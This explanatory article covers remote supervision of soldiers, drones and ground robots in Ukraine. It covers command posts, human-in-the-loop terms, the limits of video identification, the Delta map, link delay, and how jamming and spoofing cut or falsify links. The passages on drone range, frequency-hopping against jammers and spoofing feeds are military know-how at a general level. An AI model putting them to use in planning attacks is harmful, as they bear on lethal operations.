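# Remote supervision of soldiers and military robots, and the limits of human control

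## What it means to ride a mission from a distance

Remote supervision of a ground mission means following and influencing it live from somewhere else. A person in a basement, an office or another country watches drone video, sees friendly positions on a map, and talks to soldiers by radio or steers machines. Generals have directed battles by telephone and radio for about a century. Cheap drones added continuous video of the battlefield.

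A person who rides a mission follows a field unit (soldiers, robots or both) through live feeds and can speak to the unit or act in its surroundings. The feeds come from the unit or from drones above it, and can include video, position, sound and even heart rate. "Riding a mission" is a plain description, not a term of doctrine. The practice has gone furthest in Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

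### Inside a command post

Indyukhova (2026), in *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, describes a post of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade in the basement of an abandoned building north of Kharkiv, a few kilometres from the front. A battalion commander with the call sign Thunder constantly watches monitors showing video from drones and fixed cameras of unharvested corn, empty villages and burnt-out cars. Hardly anything moves, because the infantry of both armies live underground to escape the drones, so his people look for traces such as litter in a deserted street, fresh earth in a garden or a small pile of wood in a yard. One pilot found marks beside a well that looked like animal tracks, but a person might have stopped there for water, and he left them for a later check.

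Other posts differ mainly in scale. Tamar Jacoby, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, saw five men searching the pictures from about three dozen drones for hidden foxholes, while another screen combined the information on one map. In Chasiv Yar, the feed ran to the basement where the infantry themselves lived. Ukrainska Pravda's *The best job in the world* (2024) describes a 25-year-old company commander there watching the tree lines towards Bakhmut on a plasma television and spotting two Russians carrying something, "probably food".

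With a radio, someone watching a battle from a distance can also take part in it. At a house near Pokrovsk with black plastic over its windows, a duty officer called Pip follows 16 to 18 drone broadcasts at once and helps the pilots work with infantry in the trenches. In Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), he describes a tactic in which the infantry open fire with machine guns, the attackers lie down and stop watching the sky, and the drones then kill them. Neither the infantry nor the pilots could easily time that alone.

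### From event to act

Responding remotely to an event in a tree line takes eight steps. A camera or other sensor detects the event (sense). A radio or satellite link carries the signal (transmit), and a screen shows it (display). Someone works out what it shows (interpret), someone chooses what to do about it (decide), and someone passes the choice on in words or through a control stick (order). A soldier or a machine carries it out (act). News of the result then travels back (report back), often through the same camera, and the chain starts again.

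Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) follows one such chain, with times, at a command post of the 412th Nemesis Regiment, a Ukrainian drone unit. A reconnaissance drone's night camera picked up a hot shape beside a wood, which appeared on a monitor as a moving white rectangle. A scout judged it to be a tank. The chief of staff, call sign Vito, decided to attack and had his planners claim the target over a shared channel, since another unit wanted it too. No drone was ready, so the ground crew in the field had to swap one's munitions, which took seven or eight minutes. The tank was another ten minutes' flight away. With about five minutes left to fly, the screen flashed white. Someone else had hit the tank with a first-person-view drone, a small drone steered through its onboard camera. The tank reversed at full speed towards the Russian lines, and the Nemesis crew turned its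 drone back with less than 20 percent of the battery left.

Vito's decision suited the situation when he made it, but the situation had changed by the time the drone could carry it out. The feed also had no sound, so the people in the room had to guess from the flash who had fired.

The attack on the other target that night, a house that Russian troops used as a headquarters, went wrong at different steps. On the first flight, a planner could not match the night picture to the house he knew from daytime footage, and the drone returned for new batteries. On the second, the crew found the house, but wind and a poor connection spoiled their aim. On the third, the operator pressed the release button but the bomb stuck, and when it dropped, it missed the hole in the roof they were aiming for. A single fault can ruin a mission even when the other steps go well, and the person at the screen cannot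 always tell which step has failed.

### Directing soldiers, driving robots, supervising machines

What the operator sends down the chain depends on who or what is at the other end.

An operator directs soldiers with words. The soldiers see and hear what is happening around them. They can ask what the operator means, object, or notice that the advice no longer fits. If the radio fails, they go on with what they know.

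Teleoperation is the continuous remote driving of a machine, so there is no such second judgement at the far end. Indyukhova watched a Ukrainian company send a ground robot, an uncrewed land vehicle, with supplies to a position on the Kupiansk front. Its driver sat 40 kilometres away. A different person, at another post about 20 kilometres away, piloted the reconnaissance drone that accompanied and filmed it. Halfway there, the robot had to stop because an enemy drone had appeared. About an hour later it was attacked, and the people at the control point saw its cargo catch fire. The company's commander, call sign Scrooge, took the loss calmly, saying, "It's just a machine." His workshop also held a robot with a heavy machine gun, and Ukrainian units have already used armed robots in assaults.

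In supervisory control, a person sets a goal, the machine does part of the work by itself, and the person watches and steps in when needed. Ukraine's drones already work partly this way. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. That account comes from *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy.

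Soldiers and machines respond differently when they lose contact with their supervisor. Soldiers carry on, while most teleoperated machines drift off course or crash. A partly autonomous machine may continue with the last action its supervisor approved, which is useful if the approval still holds but dangerous if the scene has changed. The type of control can also change within minutes during a single mission. For example, a pilot can fly a drone by hand, select a target, and let software control the last few seconds of the dive.

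### In, on and off the loop

The best-known terms for human control classify weapons by what a person must or can do before each attack. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out an early and widely used version. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human off the loop, more commonly called "out of the loop", nobody acts between launch and attack.

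The United States military has its own names for roughly the same categories. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. If an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. "Fire and forget" homing missiles can therefore count as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, although nobody guides them after launch.

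Whether anyone has fielded a weapon with the human off the loop depends on the test used. CSIS says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, meaning a machine that takes a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack, and considers Russia's V2U drone the closest. Just Security applies the directive's narrower test of selecting and engaging targets, which the V2U, in use since February 2025, reportedly meets. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that attacked radar transmitters, arguably met it too. The narrower test matters more for control over force because a machine can choose whom to attack without planning its own route.

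The terms describe how people use a weapon as much as how engineers built it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet, as Just Security points out, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. A change of policy could move the same drone from one category to another overnight. A person can also have less control than the label suggests. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a person formally on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop.

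American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many news reports have suggested that it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a person can meet the requirement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand. Policy is moving towards looser supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" and discusses future ones in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

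The phrase "a human in the loop" also doesn't specify which human. The operator is the person at a distance who watches the feeds and directs soldiers or machines. The commander is the person with authority to order or forbid the use of force. Thunder is a commander who watches the monitors himself, but the two jobs often belong to different people. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. In total, one small drone takes three to six people. At the Nemesis post, Vito gave the orders and an operator pressed the button. Vito had come from civilian life a year earlier and did not yet hold an officer's rank, so his authority came from running the post. When the roles are divided like this, the person who has watched the feed longest may have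 no say over an attack ordered by someone who saw it for only a few seconds. The loop terms don't specify whether either of them knows enough to answer for the result, which is the concern behind the disputed standard of meaningful human control.

### The complete version, in fiction

The American writer Linda Nagata depicts the complete arrangement in her story *Codename: Delphi* (2014). Karin Larsen sits at a curved monitor 5,000 miles from the fighting and works as the "handler" of three squads at once, then four when a colleague walks out mid-shift. Palm-sized drones scout ahead of the soldiers. Her screen shows the drones' video, a map of every soldier, their vital signs and ammunition, and the running report of a battle AI. She marks a tripwire on one lieutenant's visor with a fingertip. She relays to Command another lieutenant's request to split up a squad, then relays the approval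 back. Nagata's essay for Reactor, *Wired Soldiers* (2015), explains that a squad with so many data links risks overload, so a human in the line of communication manages the data for it. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, she described the handler as an adviser who is "always peripheral to the decisions of the soldier", unlike a drone pilot, who has direct control. Her story blurs that distinction, because an adviser who sees more than the soldier does and speaks with as much certainty as Larsen is close to giving orders. When a figure on a roof aims a rifle at the lieutenant, Larsen says "Shoot to kill." The lieutenant sees that it is a boy and hesitates, and he shoots her in the shoulder, where her armour stops the bullet. Later Larsen breaks protocol and tells a soldier directly to open fire on a truck.

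Much of the technology at Larsen's desk exists in 2026. Ukraine's Delta software, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, now combines live video, AI analysis of it, identification of friend and foe, and secure messages. Distance is not a major obstacle either. Nemesis pilots can work about a thousand kilometres from the crews who launch their drones, and Scrooge told Indyukhova that people could control his night's operations "from anywhere in the world".

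Fiction is still far ahead of reality at the soldier's end of the link. No army is known to field infantry with sensors in their brains and agile powered exoskeletons, and Nagata thought the exoskeleton might be among the more fantastical elements of her book. The handler's job does not exist as she wrote it either. In the Ukrainian posts, several people share the job, and they mostly see their soldiers from above, without a full set of readings from each body.

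### A figure in a doorway

This example is invented, but its parts are real. Two soldiers leave a tree line and walk towards a house at the edge of a village. A ground robot with a camera and a machine gun rolls beside them. An operator in a basement eight kilometres back watches the house through a drone, drives the robot, and talks to the soldiers over their headsets. The commander is in the same room, with another mission on another screen. When the soldiers are 40 metres from the house, a figure appears in the doorway.

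The person on the drone's video may be an enemy soldier, a resident who never left, or someone coming out to surrender. The video leaves out much of what the operator needs to tell which, including what the person is holding. The operator can warn the soldiers and let them judge, or turn the robot's gun towards the door, which leaves the decision to fire with people who are not there. If the robot has software that recognises people and aims at them, it could wait for approval, fire unless somebody stops it, or fire with nobody watching.

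At a walking pace, the soldiers will reach the door in about half a minute. In that time, the picture has to reach the basement, someone has to interpret it, the commander has to look up from the other screen, and an answer has to get back to the soldiers. They may be able to see the figure's face, but the operator can see the yard behind the house, which is hidden from them.

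## What the feeds show and what they leave out

The operator in the basement knows the house only through sensors. A drone's camera measures light or heat, a satellite receiver locates a soldier, a microphone picks up speech, and a chest strap can count heartbeats. Each sensor covers part of the scene and updates at its own rate, so the operator has to piece the scene together.

### Video from above

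In daylight, a drone's camera records reflected light, typically at about 30 frames a second. Ukrainian units can stream the video in Full HD (1,920 pixels across), according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. The operator sees roofs, paths, vehicles and people in colour, from above or at a slant. Movement is easy to notice, but bodies are harder to make out because a standing adult seen from straight overhead is little more than a head and shoulders.

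A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that things give off, so it works in the dark. The screen usually shows differences in temperature as shades of grey, which is why the tank at the Nemesis post appeared as a white rectangle. The image lacks colour, so most of what distinguishes one uniform from another is lost. A rifle at the same temperature as the coat behind it can disappear too. Walls and ordinary window glass block the radiation, so a thermal camera can't show the inside of a house.

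Identifying what a feed shows gets harder as the drone flies higher. *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017), a pilot study, tested software trained to tell cows from people in a drone's thermal video. The software did a reasonable job below about 80 metres, but at 120 metres the share it identified correctly had dropped by 10 percent. Conditions were idealised, and nobody was trying to hide the animals.

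### Wide view or fine detail

The loss of detail follows from simple geometry. A camera that points straight down from a height h, with a viewing angle FOV, covers a strip of ground whose width is

2h · tan(FOV/2)

At 500 metres, a camera with a narrow view of 10 degrees shows a width of ground equal to 2 × 500 × tan 5°, or about 87 metres. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers 4.6 centimetres of ground, and a person half a metre wide at the shoulders spans about 11 pixels. If the operator zooms out to 60 degrees, the image covers 577 metres, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, and the same person spans fewer than two pixels.

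Many thermal cameras have far fewer pixels than daylight ones. A sensor 640 pixels wide is common, and it cuts the figures to a third:

| Viewing angle at 500 m | Ground in view | Person's width, 1,920-pixel camera | Person's width, 640-pixel camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 87 m | 11 pixels | 3.7 pixels |
| 30° | 268 m | 3.6 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 60° | 577 m | 1.7 pixels | 0.6 pixels |

The wide picture covers about 44 times as much ground as the narrow one, so an operator who zooms in on a doorway loses sight of almost 98 percent of the area previously on screen. Flying lower involves the same trade-off, since halving the height doubles the pixels on each person and halves the width in view. The narrow view also needs constant steering, because someone walking at an ordinary pace can cross it in about a minute. Two drones can cover both the village and the door, but someone then has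 to watch two screens.

How many pixels an observer needs depends on the task. The best-known rule of thumb goes back to John Johnson, who worked out in 1958 how finely an imaging system must resolve an object for an observer to make it out. Resolution is measured by how many pairs of lines, one dark and one light, would fit across the object's smaller dimension. In the version Leachtenauer gives, an observer has an even chance of detecting a military vehicle with one pair, of telling a tank from a truck with four, and of naming the model with 6.4. Each pair takes at least two pixels, so those figures come to about 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

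By that measure, the person with 11 pixels is probably recognisable as a person, but the operator has less than an even chance of learning much more. The person with fewer than two pixels may not be noticed. An even chance is a low standard for a decision about shooting. To be right nine times out of ten, an observer needs at least 1.75 times as many pixels as for an even chance, and about three and a half times as many by one of the formulas that Leachtenauer compares.

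These thresholds are only a rough guide. Engineers defined them for vehicles, but people bend, crouch and carry things. In a history of the rule, Smith, Birch and a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories conclude that it no longer reflects current research. Later models also account for weather, the surrounding scene and the object's position in it. Haze, vibration and video compression usually make the real result worse than the calculated one.

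### Tests with people who know the people

The psychologists Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2017) tested what viewers can learn from drone video shot from much closer than 500 metres. For *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone*, they filmed a university football match from the side of the pitch with a small commercial drone that never flew higher than 15 metres. They then ran four experiments with pictures of 14 players.

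In the first, forty students compared a sharp portrait with three stills from the drone and decided whether they showed the same person. When the person was the same, the students were right 48 percent of the time with the drone's built-in camera and 37 percent with a second camera of higher resolution, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the pictures showed two different people, the students were right about 70 percent of the time.

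Even people who knew the players often failed to recognise them. Ten members of the same football group, who had missed that match, tried to name the players from the stills. They correctly named 36 percent of the men they could recognise from portraits, and mistook another 27 percent for somebody else. Colleagues from the university, who didn't know who was likely to be playing, correctly named 8 percent.

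In the third experiment, members of the group watched ten-second clips instead of stills. They recognised about as many players as before but gave fewer wrong names. Seven of the viewers were in the footage, but only three recognised themselves, and one mistook himself for someone else.

In the last experiment, which set a less demanding task, thirty people judged the sex, race and age of each player from a drone still, and thirty others did the same from portraits. Answers on sex were correct 63 percent of the time from the drone stills and 99 percent from the portraits. The figures were 27 and 46 percent for age, in ten-year bands, and 42 and 74 percent for race. Viewers could answer "cannot tell", so some of the shortfall reflects uncertainty rather than error. All the players were men, which may have led some viewers to expect a few women.

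The groups were small, and the drone was cheap and had no zoom lens. A good military camera would take better pictures from the same spot. But the players stood on a plain green background in daylight, with nobody hiding or shooting, and military drones often fly much higher. The result for teammates is the most relevant to a command post, because an operator also has to recognise people he knows, the soldiers on his own side. If someone steps out of a tree line where both armies have men, the operator may not be able to tell which side he is on, even if he knows his own soldiers personally.

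Software also has trouble recognizing people from the air. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that one leading detection program lost half its performance when researchers switched it from ground photographs to drone pictures, and another lost 30 percent. In extreme cases a person filled only several pixels, and software that marks targets for an operator has to work from those same pixels.

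### Feeds from the soldiers themselves

A camera on a soldier's helmet or chest records the scene from the soldier's position, usually at 30 frames a second or more. The operator sees roughly what is in front of the wearer, including things that a roof or a tree hides from the drone. These cameras tend to have a very wide view, so they catch something whichever way the wearer turns, but the wide view reduces detail. The same formula applies, with distance in place of height. At 40 metres, a 90-degree view is 80 metres wide, and a person in it covers about 12 pixels, hardly more than in the drone's view.

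The soldier wearing the camera sees much more than the operator. A person with good eyesight can distinguish details about a centimetre apart at 40 metres, while each pixel in the camera's picture covers four centimetres at that distance. The picture also swings whenever the soldier turns their head, and it may show only grass when the soldier drops to the ground.

Position icons come from satellite receivers. A receiver typically works out its position about once a second, to within several metres in the open. It is less accurate beside walls or under trees, and often can't get a position at all in a cellar. An error of a few metres can put a soldier on the wrong side of a wall. The receiver may report its position much less often than it works it out, because each transmission uses battery power and can give the soldier away. If the icon moves once a minute, a walking soldier may be 80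 metres from where the map shows him. Even an up-to-date icon doesn't show which way he is facing or whether he is standing, lying down or hurt.

A radio transmits only while someone holds down a button, and normally only one person can speak at a time on each channel. The operator hears words, and sometimes hard breathing or gunfire behind them. Voice is the only one of these feeds that lets the operator ask a question and get an answer. It is also the only one that takes up the soldier's attention, so soldiers often say the least when they are in the most danger. The listener has the opposite problem of too much radio traffic. For *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched a duty officer coordinate units on the ground with three headsets, two over his ears and one around his neck.

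Physiological sensors are less common. A chest strap detects the heart's electrical signal, and software converts it to beats per minute. Other sensors estimate breathing or skin temperature. The operator would see a number or a coloured mark beside a name. A pulse of 160 can come from running with a heavy load, heat, fear or blood loss, and a missing pulse can mean a loose strap, so the operator has reason to call the soldier and ask what is happening. Augmented-reality headsets send information the other way, displaying it in the soldier's view.

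### Delta and Vezha

Ukraine brings many of these feeds together in Delta, which still centres on its digital map. LB.ua's *Німеччина першою отримає доступ до української системи DELTA* (2026) lists satellite images, radar, other sensors, GPS trackers and radio intercepts among its sources. Vezha handles the video. A territorial defence battalion built it for its own needs, and it became part of Delta in 2024. Drone crews, artillery and command posts can watch the same stream and talk to each other to work out what it shows, according to *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*, an announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

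James Andreasen, an American helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US assistance group for Ukraine, describes the work in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator chooses about thirty live streams from a much larger pool, by unit and area. When something appears in one of them, a person classifies it and publishes it to a layer of the map. Everyone with access to that layer sees a marker at its coordinates. Each marker has a record with the time, the picture, the source, earlier sightings and the name or handle of whoever reported it. A user who has doubts can open the picture or write to that person.

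The person who classifies the object is supposed to be only as specific as the evidence allows, so the label might be "howitzer", or just "car", "personnel" or "unknown". At the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, coloured frames on the video marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, a Russian soldier running along a tree line in red, and cases where friend and foe were hard to tell apart in orange. The orange frame is useful because it shows the operator that the identification is in doubt.

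Most Delta users don't watch the video behind each marker, and much of the system's value is that they don't have to. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, explains in Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине* that users can follow targets, positions and changes in the front line without asking neighbouring units or watching the drone video themselves. But a marker records someone's interpretation of the video. If a crew thinks a dark shape is probably a vehicle, the next unit sees a vehicle symbol that doesn't show the crew's doubt. That unit can open the original picture with a click, if it has time.

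Ukraine's Delta combat system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and troops add more than 8 million objects to its map each month, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, a 2026 statement by the Ministry of Defence. That is about three new objects every second. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* reports that more than 200,000 people now use the system, up from about 50 when Russia invaded in February 2022. In Delta's early years, according to the same article, the map filled up with entries that nobody had checked, and commanders could not tell which of the reported vehicles were real.

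The records behind the markers partly address that problem, but they don't keep a marker up to date. A marker for an enemy vehicle shows where someone last saw the vehicle. Andreasen warns that an old coordinate can send a perfectly working drone to the wrong place, and wants units to train with stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys. A blank area on the map can mean either that a crew looked and found nothing or that no crew has looked.

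Delta does seem to help soldiers know where their own side is. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas, says in CEPA's *The Heart of War* that such tools have "dramatically reduced friendly fire", though she gives no figures. Other armies want the system too, and in November 2026 Germany became the first country to sign a letter of intent to use it. Germany is due to get the software without Ukraine's operational data, so it will have to supply its own data for the map.

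### What never enters the signal

Sensors miss much of what matters on a mission. Watching the feeds more carefully can help a supervisor notice something overlooked on the screen, but it cannot reveal what no sensor captured.

Some of what the feeds leave out may be beyond the edge of the frame, under trees, inside a building or below ground. On the Khartiia Brigade's front, the infantry are underground, so a heavily defended area normally looks like empty fields on screen. Thunder told Indyukhova that if the enemy gets close to his positions, "then we've overlooked something somewhere". That will sometimes be right, but sometimes there will have been nothing above ground to see.

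A feed also leaves out whatever happened before the drone arrived. If a man waved a white cloth from a window two minutes earlier, the operator sees only a man at a window. Delta can fill such gaps for equipment. One officer opened the marker of a Russian howitzer for Méheut and Konovalova and read off when a unit had first spotted it, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. CSIS reports that Delta never deletes data. But it contains only what someone has recorded, and units have little reason to record an old woman who fetches water every morning.

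Identity and intention are even harder to determine from a feed. The football experiments show how little a drone's camera reveals about who a person is. Intention can't be seen directly, so an operator infers it from clothes, posture, movement and place, all of which can fit more than one explanation. In Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021, American crews and analysts watched people for hours before attacking them, and both times they mistook civilians for enemies.

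Local knowledge would often clear up what the feeds leave uncertain. Someone who has spent a week in the village may know which houses are still occupied, who owns the van parked by the church, and that the dog at the last house barks at everyone. The soldiers on the spot may have picked up some of this, but the operator learns it only if they think to mention it.

Finally, the feeds leave out much about the soldiers themselves. An operator can see that two of them are moving slowly, but not that one has hardly slept for three days, or that the other lost a friend in a house like this one. Fear can make a soldier freeze or fire too early, and soldiers who are used to the radio can sound calm even when they are very afraid. No sensor measures whether the two trust each other or the voice in their headsets, though this affects how they will respond to a warning.

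### Seeing, understanding, foreseeing

The operator is trying to build what researchers who study pilots and commanders call situation awareness. They divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and foreseeing what will happen next. Each level depends on the one below it but does not follow automatically from it. For example, a beginner and an expert can notice the same things, but only the expert may recognize them as signs of an ambush.

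Better video mostly improves the first level. While Indyukhova was at the Khartiia Brigade, reconnaissance reported that a civilian car had stopped for a few minutes near a small group of trees. On the screen it was a tiny rectangle in the snow. Everyone agreed that it was a car and that it had stopped, so the first level was complete. The pilot, Oleksiy, pointed out that the Russians are constantly supplying their infantry, so the stop could have been a delivery. A resident with a flat tyre would have looked the same. A sharper camera might have shown the number plate, but the operators would still have needed to know why the driver had stopped.

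The second level can also fail when the picture is good enough. The Nemesis planner saw both images clearly but could not place the house at night because he did not connect them.

Video does help with understanding when it covers a long enough period. A car that stops at the same trees three nights in a row means more than a car that stops once. The regiment that Méheut and Konovalova visited had found a hidden Russian artillery crew by using Delta to combine scattered sightings, each of which meant little alone. Keeping and comparing old observations helped more than the quality of any single one. But a shared map can't guarantee shared understanding, because its users have different goals. A supply driver may see a marker as a road to avoid, while a strike crew sees the same marker as a target.

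At the third level, video helps an operator predict movement, such as where a truck moving along a road will be in twenty seconds. It is a poor guide to what people will decide, and those decisions matter more the closer the two sides are.

### Back at the doorway

Suppose the drone is 500 metres above the village with a 10-degree field of view. From directly above the house, the roof hides the doorway and the operator may see no figure, so the drone has to move to one side and look in at an angle. At 45 degrees it is about 700 metres from the door, and the figure is roughly 8 pixels wide and 19 tall. A rifle held across the chest would be a line 14 pixels long and less than one pixel thick, as would the handle of a spade. The thermal camera shows a warm person and probably no line.

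The ground robot has a much better angle, because it is 40 metres away and level with the door. If its camera can also zoom in to 10 degrees, the figure is about 137 pixels wide, and the operator can probably see what is in the hands. But that picture is only 7 metres across, enough for the door, a strip of wall and perhaps one window, so it leaves out anyone at the corner of the house. The operator needs the drone's feed to watch the yard and the robot's feed to see the hands, and while they look at one, the scene in the other keeps changing.

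The remaining feeds add little. The map shows the two soldiers' icons, perhaps a few metres from their true positions. The house has no marker, which could mean that nobody lives there or that nobody has reported on it. If the soldiers wear chest straps, both pulses are high, as anyone's would be in that situation.

If the robot's camera shows empty hands, the operator knows more than he could have learned from the drone, but almost all of it is at the first level. A resident, a surrendering soldier and a man sent out to draw the patrol closer can all stand in a doorway with empty hands. The feeds don't show who else is inside, or what the figure saw or heard before stepping out. One of the soldiers can call out and ask, but the operator will hear the answer only if that soldier has a free hand for the radio.

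## Delay, jamming and lost connections

The operator sees video after a short delay, and his command takes effect later still. The whole exchange can take about a second on a good link. If the link is bad, the video freezes, and the operator doesn't know whether it will resume.

### Adding up the delay

Every step between the camera and the robot's motors adds delay. At 30 frames a second, an event can go unrecorded for up to 33 milliseconds. One processor then compresses the video for the link, and another decompresses it for the screen.

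Distance sets a minimum for the transmission. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator because, at a height of 35,786 kilometres, an orbit takes as long as one turn of the Earth. A signal has to climb to the satellite and come down again at the speed of light:

2 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.24 s

Sending a picture through a geostationary satellite and a command back takes at least 0.48 seconds. This minimum applies only if both stations are directly below the satellite. If both are in Ukraine, at about 49 degrees north, the satellite is at least 38,300 kilometres from each, and the two trips take at least 0.51 seconds.

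Other links have far lower minimum delays. Radio covers 20 kilometres in 0.07 milliseconds. Light in a glass fibre travels about a third slower and takes 0.1 milliseconds, so neither adds a noticeable delay. A signal takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel up to a low-orbit satellite 500 kilometres overhead and back down. The actual delay is usually tens of milliseconds, because the satellite is rarely straight overhead and the signal also passes through a ground station and part of the internet.

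The table adds up one possible case. The times for the video, the operator and the robot are illustrative.

| Step | Geostationary satellite | Direct radio |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Encoding and decoding | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Transmission of the picture | 0.26 s | under 0.001 s |
| Display | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Recognition and choice | 0.60 s | 0.60 s |
| Return of the command | 0.26 s | under 0.001 s |
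| Robot's response | 0.12 s | 0.12 s |
| Total | 1.50 s | 0.98 s |

Suppose the figure in the doorway runs at 5 metres a second. When his image appears on the operator's screen, he is already 2.6 metres ahead of it. After a total delay of 1.5 seconds, he is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 metres from where the camera recorded him, and he has left the ground robot's zoomed-in picture, which is 7 metres across. Direct radio reduces the 7.5 metres to 4.9, most of which comes from the operator's reaction time.

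An operator can compensate for link delay by aiming ahead of someone who runs in a straight line, but this fails if the person stops, turns or raises his hands. Delay matters much less for slower decisions. At the Nemesis post, changing a drone's munitions took seven or eight minutes, so half a second of delay would have made no difference to the choice of target. It could still make an order to cancel arrive too late.

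### Driving with delay

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. They delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100, and measured the robot's average speed and how far it strayed from the route. Both first became significantly worse at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings showed signs of greater mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so the drivers may have been working harder even when their driving had not clearly suffered.

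Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay, partly because they found no significant further change between 400 and 500. That limit seems high, since driving had already got worse by 300 milliseconds, and ten volunteers are too few to show that the decline stops at 400. The volunteers were also young, trained on the system and under no threat. A geostationary link exceeds even this limit before any video processing begins.

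An ordinary wireless network can also come close to it. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports delays of about 100 milliseconds from the driver to a test vehicle and 300 milliseconds back to the driver. Video contains far more data than a steering command, which probably explains much of the difference.

Slowing down helps a driver cope with delay, but the pilot of a diving drone can't do that. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling (2025) found that pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones need extremely low delay. A bomber drone hovering over a house can tolerate more delay because its pilot has time to correct the aim before dropping a bomb.

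### How links fail

A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting on the same frequency. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, explain that its effect depends on frequency, power and the direction in which the receiver's antenna points. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so if the operator's transmitter is 10 kilometres from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's signal.

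Jamming disrupts receivers, and a remotely controlled drone depends on at least two. The drone receives commands, and the operator's station receives video. If an enemy blocks only one of these signals, the operator may still see the video but be unable to steer, or still be able to steer but have no video.

Some attacks give the command post false information while the link still appears to work. A false satellite-navigation signal can make a receiver calculate the wrong position, so a soldier's icon stays on the map but in the wrong place. Watling and Sylvia also describe how an attacker could make a camera repeat the same five seconds of video, so the command post would keep seeing a calm scene after the situation had changed.

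Terrain cuts links without any help from an enemy. Control radios work best with a clear line of sight, which buildings and trees interrupt. Over perfectly flat ground, the Earth's curve limits the range to roughly

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) km

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A drone at 100 metres can reach a 10-metre mast 54 kilometres away. For a ground robot with its antenna at 1 metre, the figure is 17 kilometres, and a single wood can reduce it to much less. A diving drone has the same problem. If the mast is 20 kilometres from the target, the drone drops below the horizon at a height of about 3 metres. If there is a row of trees in the way, the picture goes earlier, just when the pilot most needs it. A second drone can relay the signal from above, but it also needs a working link.

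Power and antennas limit range as well. A pilot interviewed for Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, said an unmodified Mavic, a small commercial drone, can fly 3 kilometres. With better antennas and signal boosters, his unit gets 15 kilometres out and back, with luck and no jamming.

Pilots look for frequencies that the enemy isn't jamming. In 2023, FPV drones mainly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy found that by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a range too wide for the jammers along the front to cover fully. Alex, a trainer from a Ukrainian drone unit, says in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) that Russian systems cover almost the whole range but can't run day and night because there isn't enough power or people. Crews often switch them on only after they notice a drone,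 so a pilot who hits the target on the first attempt may finish before the jamming starts. Some drones carry two or three receivers on separate frequencies, in case one fails.

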